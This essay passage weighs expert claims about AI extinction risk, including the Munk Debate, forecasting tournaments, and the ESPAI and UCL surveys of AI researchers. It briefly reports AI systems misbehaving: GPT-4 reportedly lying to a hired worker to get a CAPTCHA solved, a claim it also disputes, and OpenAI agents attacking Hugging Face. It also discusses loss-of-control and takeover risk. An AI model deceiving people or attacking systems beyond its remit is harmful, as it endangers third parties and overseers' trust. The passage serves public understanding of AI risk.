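Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute who studies AI and cognitive science, gave Griffiths an example of exaggerated coverage. The *New York Times* reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and lied to him about why. Mitchell looked into the story and told Griffiths that the model couldn't access the web, and that a person had guided it with prompts, suggested using a hired worker, and typed everything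 in.

If she is right, the story misled readers about what an AI system had done on its own. That is a serious fault in reporting, but it doesn't show that reporters quote too many worried experts. Coverage from the same month suggests that LeCun had little trouble being heard. The headline of *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 15 June 2023) paired a survey of chief executives with LeCun's view that the threat was "preposterously ridiculous". LeCun told the BBC that week that the fear of a takeover was "a projection of human nature on machines", according to Digital Trends' *AI 'godfather' says fears of existential threat are overblown*.

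Taylor's headline does support the skeptics in another way. Half of it is about the fears of business leaders, who are not experts on neural networks, and a hurried reader could easily mistake those fears for informed opinion. LeCun advised people to ignore chief executives on jobs because they have a "vested interest" in making their products look powerful, and that reason would apply here too. In the same interview, published by Fortune (2026), he said that some high school students are depressed because they have read that AI will cause human extinction. Editors should take that harm seriously, but it doesn't affect whether the warnings are true.

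### Mitchell, Ng and Li

Besides LeCun, skeptics often cite Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who led the creation of ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures used to train AlexNet. The three have said quite different things. In 2015 Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, meaning that the problem was too remote to work on. No program could hold a decent conversation then, so someone who repeats the comparison today has to argue that the problem is still as remote.

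Li, who later opposed a California bill on AI safety, told the *Guardian* in 2023 that she was more concerned about the risks that are already here. She was comparing her worries, and could still think the chance of extinction is one in a million or one in fifty. Skeptics can reasonably cite her for the view that present harms deserve more attention, but her remark gives little support to the claim that extinction won't happen.

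Mitchell denies the danger more directly than the other two. She told Griffiths that current systems "have no agency of their own" and want nothing, and that language models lack the understanding of the world that people get from having bodies and dealing with one another. She thought the misuse of AI by malicious people was the only plausible route to catastrophe, and she doubted even that, because modern society has many layers of protection against a sudden shock. But she said she couldn't possibly answer a question about AI in 500 years' time, so people who quote her should make clear that her denial covers only the near future.

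### A panel of five

*Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025), published in *The Conversation*, presents the views of its five contributors, three of whom said that AI poses no existential risk. This result is tempting for a skeptic to cite because it looks like a vote. The article introduces the five simply as experts and doesn't explain how the editors chose them. The editors may have picked people with relevant knowledge who were willing to write, which is a sensible way to commission an article but not to measure expert opinion. If they had replaced one of the three with someone who disagreed, the majority would have been reversed.

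The question was also vague because it set no date or probability, so two people who both put the chance of extinction at 2% could have answered it differently. The introduction to the answers states that there is "no consensus", and a skeptic who quotes the three-to-two result ought to quote that as well. Anyone who dismisses the split among the three laureates because three people are too few can't then rely on a three-to-two majority.

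### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023 the Munk Debates held a debate before a paying audience in Toronto on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and Tegmark argued for the motion, and LeCun and Mitchell argued against it. Before the speeches, 67% of the audience voted for the motion and 33% against, and 92% said they might change their minds, according to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*. The electronic vote at the end failed, so Griffiths, the moderator, asked for a show of hands, called it a draw for the time being, and promised to email everyone a ballot.

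The page for Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the official result as a three-point swing against the motion, which would make the final vote about 64% to 36% in favor. LeCun and Mitchell, who opposed the motion, won because the Munk Debates award victory to the side that gains votes. Both sides can therefore cite the result truthfully, skeptics for the shift in votes and risk proponents for the final majority.

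Neither side should make much of the vote. People who returned the emailed ballot may have differed from those who didn't. A week later, Munk Debates (2023) also carried a summary according to which only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but a net swing doesn't show how many people switched. If about 9% of the people on each side had switched, the larger side would have lost six points and gained three, producing the same net swing. A swing this small towards the minority is therefore consistent with the speeches having unsettled both sides equally. The voters were also members of the public, so even a landslide would have shown only which experts they found persuasive.

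In the podcast blurb for *Be it Resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat*, the Munk Debates organisers credited Bengio with the Turing Award but described LeCun only by his jobs and research fields, though he had won the same award. Anyone who read only the blurb would have thought that just one side had a Turing Award winner. In the hall, Griffiths introduced both men as winners.

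The debaters also appealed to the standing of experts in their interviews before the debate. Bengio cited LeCun, his opponent, among the experts who thought that machines smarter than people could come in just a few years. Citing LeCun was clever because nobody could accuse him of alarmism, but LeCun gave no such date in his own interview and said that essential components were still missing. Tegmark quoted Alan Turing's 1951 warning that people would probably lose control of intelligent machines, and pointed to the "who's who in AI" who had just signed a statement on extinction.

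LeCun appealed to a different kind of seniority, the time spent thinking about the subject. He said that Hinton had had "some sort of epiphany" a few months earlier, when he decided that human-level AI was closer than he had thought, and had only then started to consider the consequences. "Some of us have been thinking about this for a long time," LeCun added. It is reasonable to give less weight to a worry that is a few months old. But LeCun's standard favours Tegmark, who had written a book about the subject years before, and it no longer counts against Hinton, who has now had more than three years to reconsider and is more worried than he was.

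LeCun and Mitchell voted the same way for different reasons. He thought that engineers would eventually build machines smarter than people and would make them safe, while she thought that such machines were far off. A listener can take reassurance from both reasons, but only one of the two experts supports each. Someone who gives Mitchell a 50% chance of being right that such machines won't arrive in the next few decades, and LeCun a 90% chance of being right that they'll be safe if they do, is being generous to both and is still left with a 5% chance of dangerous machines.

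After the debate, some viewers on Bengio's side complained that Mitchell had dismissed the worries of leading experts as ungrounded speculation. They thought she needed strong evidence to say this about Turing Award winners discussing their own technology. The complaint relies too much on rank. A forecast without much evidence is speculative whoever makes it, and Hinton himself now says experts make these estimates on instinct.

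Mitchell had also given reasons in the debate, saying that researchers had wrongly predicted superintelligent machines in the 1950s and 1960s, and that a machine smarter than people in every way would understand what people really wanted. Hinton accepts something like the second point in his example about carbon dioxide, but doubts that a machine that understood people's wishes would necessarily care about them. Mitchell's critics have a stronger case when they say that her own confidence is also speculative. The early forecasts show that predictions of superintelligence can fail, but not that today's will.

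### Citing LeCun's prize and dismissing Hinton's

The most obvious double standard would be for a skeptic to cite LeCun's Turing Award as a reason to believe him while denying that the same award gives Hinton and Bengio any authority. No prominent skeptic has clearly done both. Jensen Huang comes close to the second half when he says that a number doesn't become scientific because a scientist said it, but there is no clear case of him relying on LeCun's standing. Jordan judges people by whether they do engineering work and doesn't appeal to prizes. Forlini, whose interview brought LeCun's reassurance to a large audience, told readers in her first paragraph that he shared the award with two people who are deeply concerned.

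LeCun doesn't base his argument on the prize either. In his exchange with Hinton in 2023 he objected to the other experts' assumptions, and he told Griffiths that Hinton and Bengio were friends he disagreed with. His advice not to listen to chief executives is harder to defend, because he now chairs a company whose world models compete with the language models he calls a dead end. He could answer that he asks people to trust him as a scientist. He could also say that the executives he criticises promote the power of their products while he plays it down, but playing down language models is also good for his own business.

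## The case for giving expert forecasts of extinction little weight

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists from Princeton University, argue that no expert's estimate of the danger deserves belief, at least when a government is deciding what to do. People who cite Hinton and people who cite LeCun, by contrast, agree that some expert's estimate does, and disagree about whose. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, makes their case. They object to a state restricting people's freedom because of a number it can't justify to those people, but not to academics forecasting extinction or companies using the forecasts privately.

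### Why nobody can check the numbers

Forecasters usually defend a probability by pointing to similar past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, known as a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice of class might change even this estimate by 20%. For extinction through AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these tells anyone how likely companies are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Counting the deaths that AI has caused so far wouldn't help either. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, points out that the count would probably give a very low risk, but only for today's technology.

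Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied forecasting for decades, is more hopeful about forecasting unusual events. He says a forecaster could treat Greece's possible exit from the euro in 2015, which looked unique, as one more failed negotiation or one more withdrawal from an international agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that extinction through AI is far less like anything in the past, though they concede that the difference is one of degree. Past cases therefore have some value, but two sensible people can choose different ones and reach estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred.

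A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones, and physics helps them work out how big an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but that comparison is much less reliable than the astronomers' assumptions and has no bearing on whether people would lose control of such AI.

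A forecaster with no past cases or theory to rely on might still ask to be trusted because of a good track record. The AI as Normal Technology essay answers this with a thought experiment about two forecasters. One always reports the true probability of an event. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so she overstates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of ten thousand. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only 1% of questions, and then only slightly. On the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, the average gap is around 0.0001 per question, which luck easily hides. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that being 95% sure of telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with this score, and about a trillion with the Brier score, another common measure.

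Those totals assume the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough, or roughly 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%. A patient organiser could run such a contest, so Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call this kind of error undetectable. But the winner would only have shown skill at forecasting rare but ordinary events, such as dam failures, and nobody would know whether that skill extended to human extinction.

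Amanda Shendruk, who writes the newsletter Not-Ship, took up their argument in September 2026 in response to Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) calls such a figure "a hunch with a percent sign". She says anyone who accepts it is trusting the expert's reputation, because there is no method to trust. She is right that a percentage makes a guess look like a measurement. However, she misstates Hubinger's "next decade" as "by 2030", which is about six years too early. She adds that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have always been wrong. That proves little, since nobody would be left to record a correct prediction.

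Narayanan and Kapoor have revised some of their views since 2024, but apparently not their view of extinction probabilities. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, repeated that probabilities of AI risk "lack meaningful epistemic foundations". After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They now call for urgent work on defences against cyberattacks and on ways to control AI agents, but their summary of what they have revised doesn't mention extinction probabilities.

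### When expert judgment is reliable

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, while another psychologist, Gary Klein, studied firefighters and others whose quick decisions were often excellent. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's intuition is reliable under two conditions. The situation must be regular enough that what the expert notices is a good sign of what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Experienced firefighters and nurses often meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or forecast politics many years ahead don't.

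Training neural networks meets the conditions fairly well. A researcher who expects a new design to work better can try it and often find out within days, and the three laureates have decades of such practice. But they have had no comparable practice in predicting whether a civilisation will lose control of its machines, because none of them has seen it happen. Kahneman and Klein also warned that people who are skilled at one part of their work can feel just as sure about parts in which they have no skill, so Hinton's or LeCun's confidence about extinction is little evidence that either is right.

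Years without a catastrophe also provide little feedback. Suppose one expert puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% a year and another at 1%. The first would give humanity a 99% chance of surviving the next ten years, and the second about 90%. If humanity does survive, both experts can say they expected it.

Tetlock reached a similar conclusion after scoring more than 80,000 forecasts, collected over about twenty years from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports that on average they did little better than chance, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that a trend would continue. His later tournaments did identify a small group of "superforecasters" who were consistently accurate about world events, and training improved other people's forecasts. But most of those questions had answers within about a year,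 so participants could learn from their mistakes.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Tetlock also helped organise a tournament on threats to humanity, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider the best exercise of its kind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 superforecasters and experts on particular risks made forecasts over four months in 2022. They worked first alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning. The organisers rewarded accuracy and explanations that improved other people's forecasts. They could not check forecasts about 2100 in time to award prizes, so they scored long-range answers by how well each person predicted the other participants' answers.

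The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The AI experts also disagreed widely among themselves. A quarter gave 12% or more, and a quarter gave 0.25% or less.

Months of argument during the tournament hardly narrowed the gap between forecasts. According to the tournament's report, "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants, who could earn money by persuading others. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. In its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two groups looked for events before 2030 that would most change their minds.

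A lack of evidence to settle the question would explain this stalemate. Stubbornness could also explain it, but less convincingly, because superforecasters earned their title partly by changing their minds when the evidence changed. Narayanan and Kapoor note that many of the disagreements stemmed from differences of worldview that go well beyond AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that the organisers could score by mid-2025. Both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The experts had given that result an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. The experts also gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters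 to the scores AI achieved on three other tests. Multiplying the ratios between the groups' probabilities on all four questions gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this counts a single surprise, that AI improved faster than expected, four times.

Over all 38 questions, which also covered energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical member of each group did no better than a simple forecast of no change or a continuation of current trends, though combining everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. Members of the public did much worse, and their average score would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of participants. Shendruk is therefore wrong to say without qualification that expert guesses are no better than anyone else's.

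Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in "AI as Normal Technology" that anyone who puts any stock in these extinction estimates should prefer the superforecasters', because past research had found that subject experts forecast worse than trained forecasters. The experts in this tournament did not forecast worse, which undercuts that argument. It also undercuts skeptics who cite 0.38% as the figure from the better forecasters. Risk proponents can't treat 3% as vindicated either, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-run questions and the size of their long-run risk estimates.

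### What Hinton, LeCun and other researchers predicted

Hinton made his best-known failed forecast at a conference in Toronto in 2016. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals were still hiring radiologists in 2025, when he told the *New York Times* that he had been speaking only about image analysis and had got the timing wrong but not the direction. He was right that computers would become good at reading scans. But a student choosing a career needed to know what would happen to the job, which also depends on hospitals, patients and the law, and Hinton had no special knowledge of those.

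LeCun erred in the other direction. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object lying on it, because everybody knows this but no text explains it. By 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 could correctly answer what happens to the object. LeCun can reply that a right answer doesn't prove a reliable understanding of the physical world, which he still thinks language models lack. But he chose the example himself to show what a language model could never learn from text.

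Larger groups of researchers have also been surprised. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 results of AI Impacts' Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Respondents, who were AI researchers, forecast when AI would be able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 27 years, or by about 2050.

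On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step of the 17-million-line computer proof was valid. That September, OpenAI had released a solution to another Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

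The survey's definition makes the miss slightly worse. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to, so this one may have been feasible well before anyone announced a proof. However, a forecast of 50% within 27 years still implies about a 7% chance of success in the first three years, if the chance is the same every year. This miss alone could therefore be chance, but the tournament's participants had also expected slower progress in mathematics than AI made.

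Researchers' forecasts can also change suddenly. In the 2016 survey, they gave machines a 50% chance of beating people at every task by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey but 2047 in the 2023 survey, the first after ChatGPT's release. Grace and colleagues caution that the respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

Famous mistakes are a biased sample of anyone's record because people retell failed predictions more often than correct ones. Hinton and LeCun, for example, were both right about neural networks. The tournament is better evidence than these anecdotes because its organisers fixed the questions before anyone knew the answers.

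### From capabilities to catastrophe

Suppose an expert had correctly predicted every advance in AI since 2012. Her forecasts of what AI will be able to do next would deserve attention, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a record of predicting such milestones counts as evidence. But to estimate the risk of extinction, she multiplies the chance that someone builds extremely capable AI by the chance that such AI would then wipe out humanity, and her record tests only her estimate of the first.

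The tournament's figures show how much depends on the second part. Suppose the superforecasters now accepted that they had underestimated the chance of powerful AI by 2100, and raised only that probability. To get from their 0.38% estimate of extinction to the AI experts' 3%, they would have to multiply it by about eight. Since no probability can exceed 100%, this is possible only if it started below about 13%. If it started at 50%, raising it to 100% would only double their estimate of extinction, to 0.76%. The rest of the gap would have to come from different views about what such AI would do, and a mathematics contest cannot show who is right about that.

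LeCun's mistake about the table therefore weakens his claim that people have plenty of time, because that claim depends on what language models can't do. It doesn't refute his view that engineers can make advanced AI safe. Similarly, Hinton's mistake about radiologists is better evidence of how well he predicts timing than of whether a superintelligent machine would turn on its makers.

### Grace's reply

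Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, accepts much of this criticism. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, she writes that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. She says people should treat them as rough estimates and study the problems further before acting on the exact numbers. She still gives two reasons for listening to researchers' guesses.

Researchers' answers show that some people who work in AI are worried about extinction. People have often assumed that nobody in the field is, which would be a good reason for the public to relax if it were true. The answers are evidence of this worry even if the researchers are poor forecasters. A passenger who hears that several of the airline's mechanics are uneasy about a plane learns that they don't all think it is safe, even if none of them can calculate the odds of a crash. The passenger would want somebody to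 inspect the plane, and Grace likewise concludes that the danger from AI deserves serious investigation.

Grace's other reason is that policy depends on guesses anyway. A government that speeds up a technology is guessing at its benefits and dangers as much as one that slows it down. She argues that when no trustworthy model exists, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unspoken guesses of whoever has to decide.

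A minister who rejects a safety rule purely on cost is acting as if the chance of catastrophe were below some threshold, even if she has never named a figure. If the rule costs 1 unit, a catastrophe would cost 1,000, and the rule would remove a tenth of the risk, that threshold is 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that the costs and the reduction in risk are just as uncertain as the chance of catastrophe. In their 2025 paper they also argue that nobody knows how to quantify the cost of limiting people's freedom without a justification those people can accept.

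Instead of relying on forecasts, the Knight First Amendment Institute paper recommends policies that help, or at least do no harm, whatever the risk turns out to be. These include research on AI risks, protection for whistleblowers and early warning systems, all of which someone who agrees with Hinton could support. But the paper also recommends policies, such as encouraging companies to release their models openly, that it admits might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. It advises governments to pursue these cautiously for now. That advice makes sense only if the danger of losing control is fairly small or distant, so it also depends on a guess about the risk.

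A guess without a percentage can still be wrong, as the two had to admit when companies hadn't taken the precautions they expected, but it is harder to score. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to their 2024 essay, an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus similarly argues that probabilities let the public see who predicts AI progress well. That benefit largely disappears for forecasts of extinction, since nobody would survive to score a correct warning.

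### Applying the argument to reassurance

If nobody can estimate the risk of extinction, a low estimate deserves no more deference than a high one. This applies equally to Hinton's 10% to 20%, LeCun's belief that the risk is minuscule, and the 0.38% from the tournament's superforecasters. A skeptic can't use this argument to dismiss Hinton's estimate and then cite the superforecasters' estimate to reassure people.

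Experts who refuse to give a number deserve the same caution. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, states flatly that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create superintelligent AI. He also writes that nobody knows whether such machines are possible, and that if they are, they are "many, many key technical innovations away". It is hard to see how he can know how many inventions are missing for a machine that nobody knows how to build. He argues that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough, and readers can judge that argument on its merits. But they shouldn't treat his confidence as evidence if they wouldn't treat Hubinger's that way.

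Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. They write that people can't know whether the forecasts are too high, and they want policies that suit a range of possible risks. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers didn't intend, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that further research could help settle this. That is a much weaker claim than saying the risk is zero. Their example of a speculative risk is an asteroid that in early 2025 seemed to have a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Astronomers kept measuring until they knew more. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a group that expects AI to advance very quickly, disputes that anyone can put such risks in a separate category and give them less attention.

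They are less even-handed elsewhere. Their 2024 essay gives several reasons why forecasters might overestimate the danger, but mentions only in a footnote that forecasters might underestimate it. They also write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk", which is itself a forecast about extinction. Aryeh L. Englander, a reader, asked in a comment how they could be confident of this if the forecasts are so unreliable.

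The footnote's answer is that the burden of proof is on people who want to restrict freedom, so their high estimates need the closest scrutiny. This is consistent as a rule for governments, because a state can reasonably demand strong reasons before it bans something, even if it doesn't know how dangerous the thing is. But someone worried about AI risk could turn the rule around and say that companies should have to justify imposing a possible risk on billions of people who never agreed to it. Which side has to prove its case is a political question, and settling it in the companies' favour gives no reason to think that the risk is low.

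Shendruk doesn't apply her test to reassuring claims. She argues that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing, such as fraud with faked videos. It is sensible to deal with known harms first when nobody can measure the unknown ones. But to call the risk of extinction a distraction rather than a second problem, she has to assume that extinction is unlikely, which by her own argument nobody can know.

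## What surveys of AI researchers show

Surveys can estimate how many AI researchers fear extinction, even though researchers may be bad at forecasting it. Risk proponents usually cite ESPAI, in which the median respondent in 2023 gave a 5% or 10% chance of extinction or something comparable, depending on the wording. Skeptics cite a larger survey from University College London (UCL), in which about 3% of researchers named existential risk as their main worry. The two teams asked different questions, so their results do not necessarily contradict each other.

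### What each team asked

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone they could find who had published the year before at six leading venues for AI research. They offered $50 for taking part and got 2,778 replies from 18,459 working email addresses, a response rate of 15%. Nearly every respondent answered two questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. For the first, they were to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people, and estimate how likely the long-run result was to be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The second had three versions, and each respondent saw one at random.

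| Question | Median in 2022 (number of answers) | Median in 2023 (number of answers) | Mean in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an extremely bad outcome, assuming machines surpass people at every task | 5% (559) | 5% (2,704) | 9% |
| Chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% (149) | 5% (1,321) | 16% |
| Chance that people's inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% (162) | 10% (661) | 19% |
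| Chance that AI advances cause it within 100 years | not asked | 5% (655) | 14% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance. But 68% thought good outcomes from such machines were more likely than bad ones.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the UCL team, which emailed 99,516 people in the summer of 2024. The team chose them at random from people who had written AI papers in a large online archive, and did not pay them. It analysed 4,260 responses. The survey did not ask for probabilities. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered in their own words. The team sorted these answers by hand into 51 categories, placing each answer in up to three.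 Existential risk got 3.4%, and malicious use, the most common worry, got only 10.6%.

### Why both results can be true

A researcher who thinks AI has a 5% chance of ending human life can still be more worried about misinformation, which is already happening. She would count as worried in ESPAI but would not be among the UCL survey's 3%.

A low score on the UCL question is weak evidence that researchers are unconcerned about a risk. Only 8.8% of respondents named misinformation, but when ESPAI asked how much concern various AI scenarios deserve over the next thirty years, 86% of those who answered said that the spread of false information deserves "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The samples were different, but most of that gap must come from the fact that ESPAI asked people to rate each worry, while the UCL question asked them to name one.

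Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting for the UCL team, wrote a popular account of the results titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* The headline includes the answer "Our survey suggests not". The survey can't support that answer, because the team asked what worried researchers most, not whether extinction worried them at all. Karanam is more careful in the article itself, writing that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI or aligning it with human values. That group was 4.0%, and another 1.0% worried about people losing their power to act. Together with the 3.4%, these groups total at most 8.4%, because one answer could count in several categories.

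The UCL survey is still useful to skeptics. If 40% of researchers really give extinction or a similar outcome a 10% chance, then no more than about one in twelve of those researchers would have named existential risk as their main worry. That is strange, because most people who expected a one-in-ten chance of everyone dying would presumably mention it. Perhaps they think the danger is far off, since most of the ESPAI questions set no date. Or they may have given a number only because someone asked for one, without having thought much about the subject before or since. Either way, the ESPAI percentages don't show that researchers think about extinction from day to day.

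The two teams also surveyed different groups. The UCL list included scientists from other fields who use AI as a tool and social scientists who study it, while ESPAI included only authors at leading AI venues. Only 51% of the UCL respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at almost anything, is inevitable. Of those who agreed, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. A researcher who doesn't expect such machines has little reason to fear them, but for one of the ESPAI questions, respondents had to assume that such machines will exist.

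O'Donovan and colleagues also cite Luye Bao and colleagues' survey of 2,352 AI scientists. About 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, twice the share among the public. A scientist in that group could truthfully emphasize the risks in one interview and the benefits in another.

### How much the wording matters

The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction was 5%, but the median for extinction through loss of control of AI was 10%. These answers are inconsistent, because the second outcome is one form of the first and so can't be more likely. The same pattern appeared in 2022 and 2023. Different people answered the two questions, but they were assigned at random, so the two groups should have held similar views. Mentioning a lack of control probably made the danger easier to imagine.

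Wording had a much bigger effect on the researchers' dates. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would have an even chance of beating people at every task, the forecast was 2047. When they asked about every occupation, it was 2116, even though occupations seem to consist of tasks. The form of the question mattered too. Some respondents gave the year by which they expected a given chance of success, and others gave the chance of success by a given year. The forecast for every task was 17 years with the first method and 34 with the second. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, counts such effects among the main limitations of expert surveys.

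The most extreme case comes from an experiment on college graduates. Some saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and were asked to state the risk from AI as "1 in X". Their answers were almost a million times lower than those of people who gave percentages. A skeptic could argue that ESPAI's 5% is also just what people write when they mean "very unlikely".

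AI Impacts replies that someone who meant a tiny number would more naturally write 0% or 1%. It would also be odd for 5% to mean almost nothing when many other respondents wrote 10% or 50%. Respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or slightly higher numbers, which suggests that reflection doesn't sharply lower the estimates. These are decent arguments, but AI Impacts could test them directly by giving the lightning example to a random part of its next sample.

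The meaning of the bad outcome is also unclear, which Grace lists among the survey's serious limitations. The phrase "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" covers both extinction and futures in which billions of people are alive but have permanently lost control of their own affairs, and nobody knows how respondents divided their 5% between the two. Some mentioned risks other than extinction in their written comments. Headlines that reported a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore claimed more than the researchers had said.

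Other surveys use "catastrophe" for much smaller disasters. In *Prioritization of Risks* (2026), 272 experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe from 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, but a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as one. That 10% isn't comparable with ESPAI's, which refers to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

### The slogan about half of AI researchers

The well-known claim that half of AI researchers give a 10% chance of human extinction from AI comes from the 2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts invited 4,271 people who had published at two machine-learning conferences, and 738 (about 17%) replied. Of these, 162 answered the question about extinction or disempowerment through people's inability to control AI. Their median answer was 10%, so at least half gave 10% or more.

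People who repeated the slogan dropped several qualifications. They described the respondents as AI researchers in general, although five out of six people invited had not replied. They left out disempowerment, which made the outcome sound more like certain death than the question did. They also cited the question wording that had produced the highest number. Another 149 respondents had answered the more general question about extinction or disempowerment, and their median was 5%. A writer who knew both results and reported only the 10% was selecting evidence for the conclusion it supported.

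AI Impacts showed the question to a random subset of respondents so that it could ask more questions without making the survey longer. Some of the people who debunked the slogan made a worse mistake when they pointed out that only 162 people had answered, or fewer than 4% of those invited, as though the other 576 respondents had seen the question and declined it. A random subset of 162 is small but usable. If exactly half of all respondents held an opinion, a sample of that size would usually come within about eight percentage points of the right figure. The 3,533 people who never replied are a much bigger problem because they were not a random subset of those invited.

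The slogan was also close to the truth about the respondents. Of the 559 people who answered the question about extremely bad outcomes, 48% gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. By 2023 that share had fallen to 38%, though 51% gave at least 10% on the question about control. An accurate wording for 2023 would have been "between about two-fifths and a half of those who replied".

### The people who did not answer

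Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey think differently from those who don't. Suppose that 40% of respondents are concerned, meaning that they give extinction or similar at least a 10% chance. If concerned researchers were r times as likely to answer as the rest, the true share of concerned researchers would be

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6r)

If concerned researchers were twice as likely as others to answer, the true share would be 25%, and if they were three times as likely, it would be 18%. If they were instead half as likely to answer, perhaps because they were too busy or found the subject too depressing, the true share would be 57%.

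For the true share to be 5%, concerned researchers would have to be about 13 times as likely to answer as unconcerned ones, and the 15% response rate rules even that out. Forty percent of the 2,778 respondents is about 1,100 people, or 6% of everyone AI Impacts invited. The true share would therefore be about 6% even if every researcher who didn't respond was unconcerned. A skeptic can reasonably believe that the true figure is 20%, but not that only a few eccentric researchers are concerned.

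The same arithmetic gives a minimum close to zero for the UCL survey, because the 3.4% who named existential risk were about 126 people, or roughly one in 800 of those invited. A high response rate is valuable because it limits how wrong the result can be, but it doesn't show how wrong the result is. A survey that 60% of people answer can still mislead if the other 40% share an opinion, and one with a 5% response rate can be accurate if people ignored it for reasons unrelated to AI.

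AI Impacts has published some evidence about how strong the bias was. Its invitation called the subject "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so most people had no obvious way of knowing that the survey dealt with extinction. Of those who began answering, 95% reached the end, so it is unlikely that many annoyed skeptics quit partway through. About 15% of the people who looked at the first pages left without answering anything. If all of them were unconcerned, including them would reduce the 40% to about 34%.

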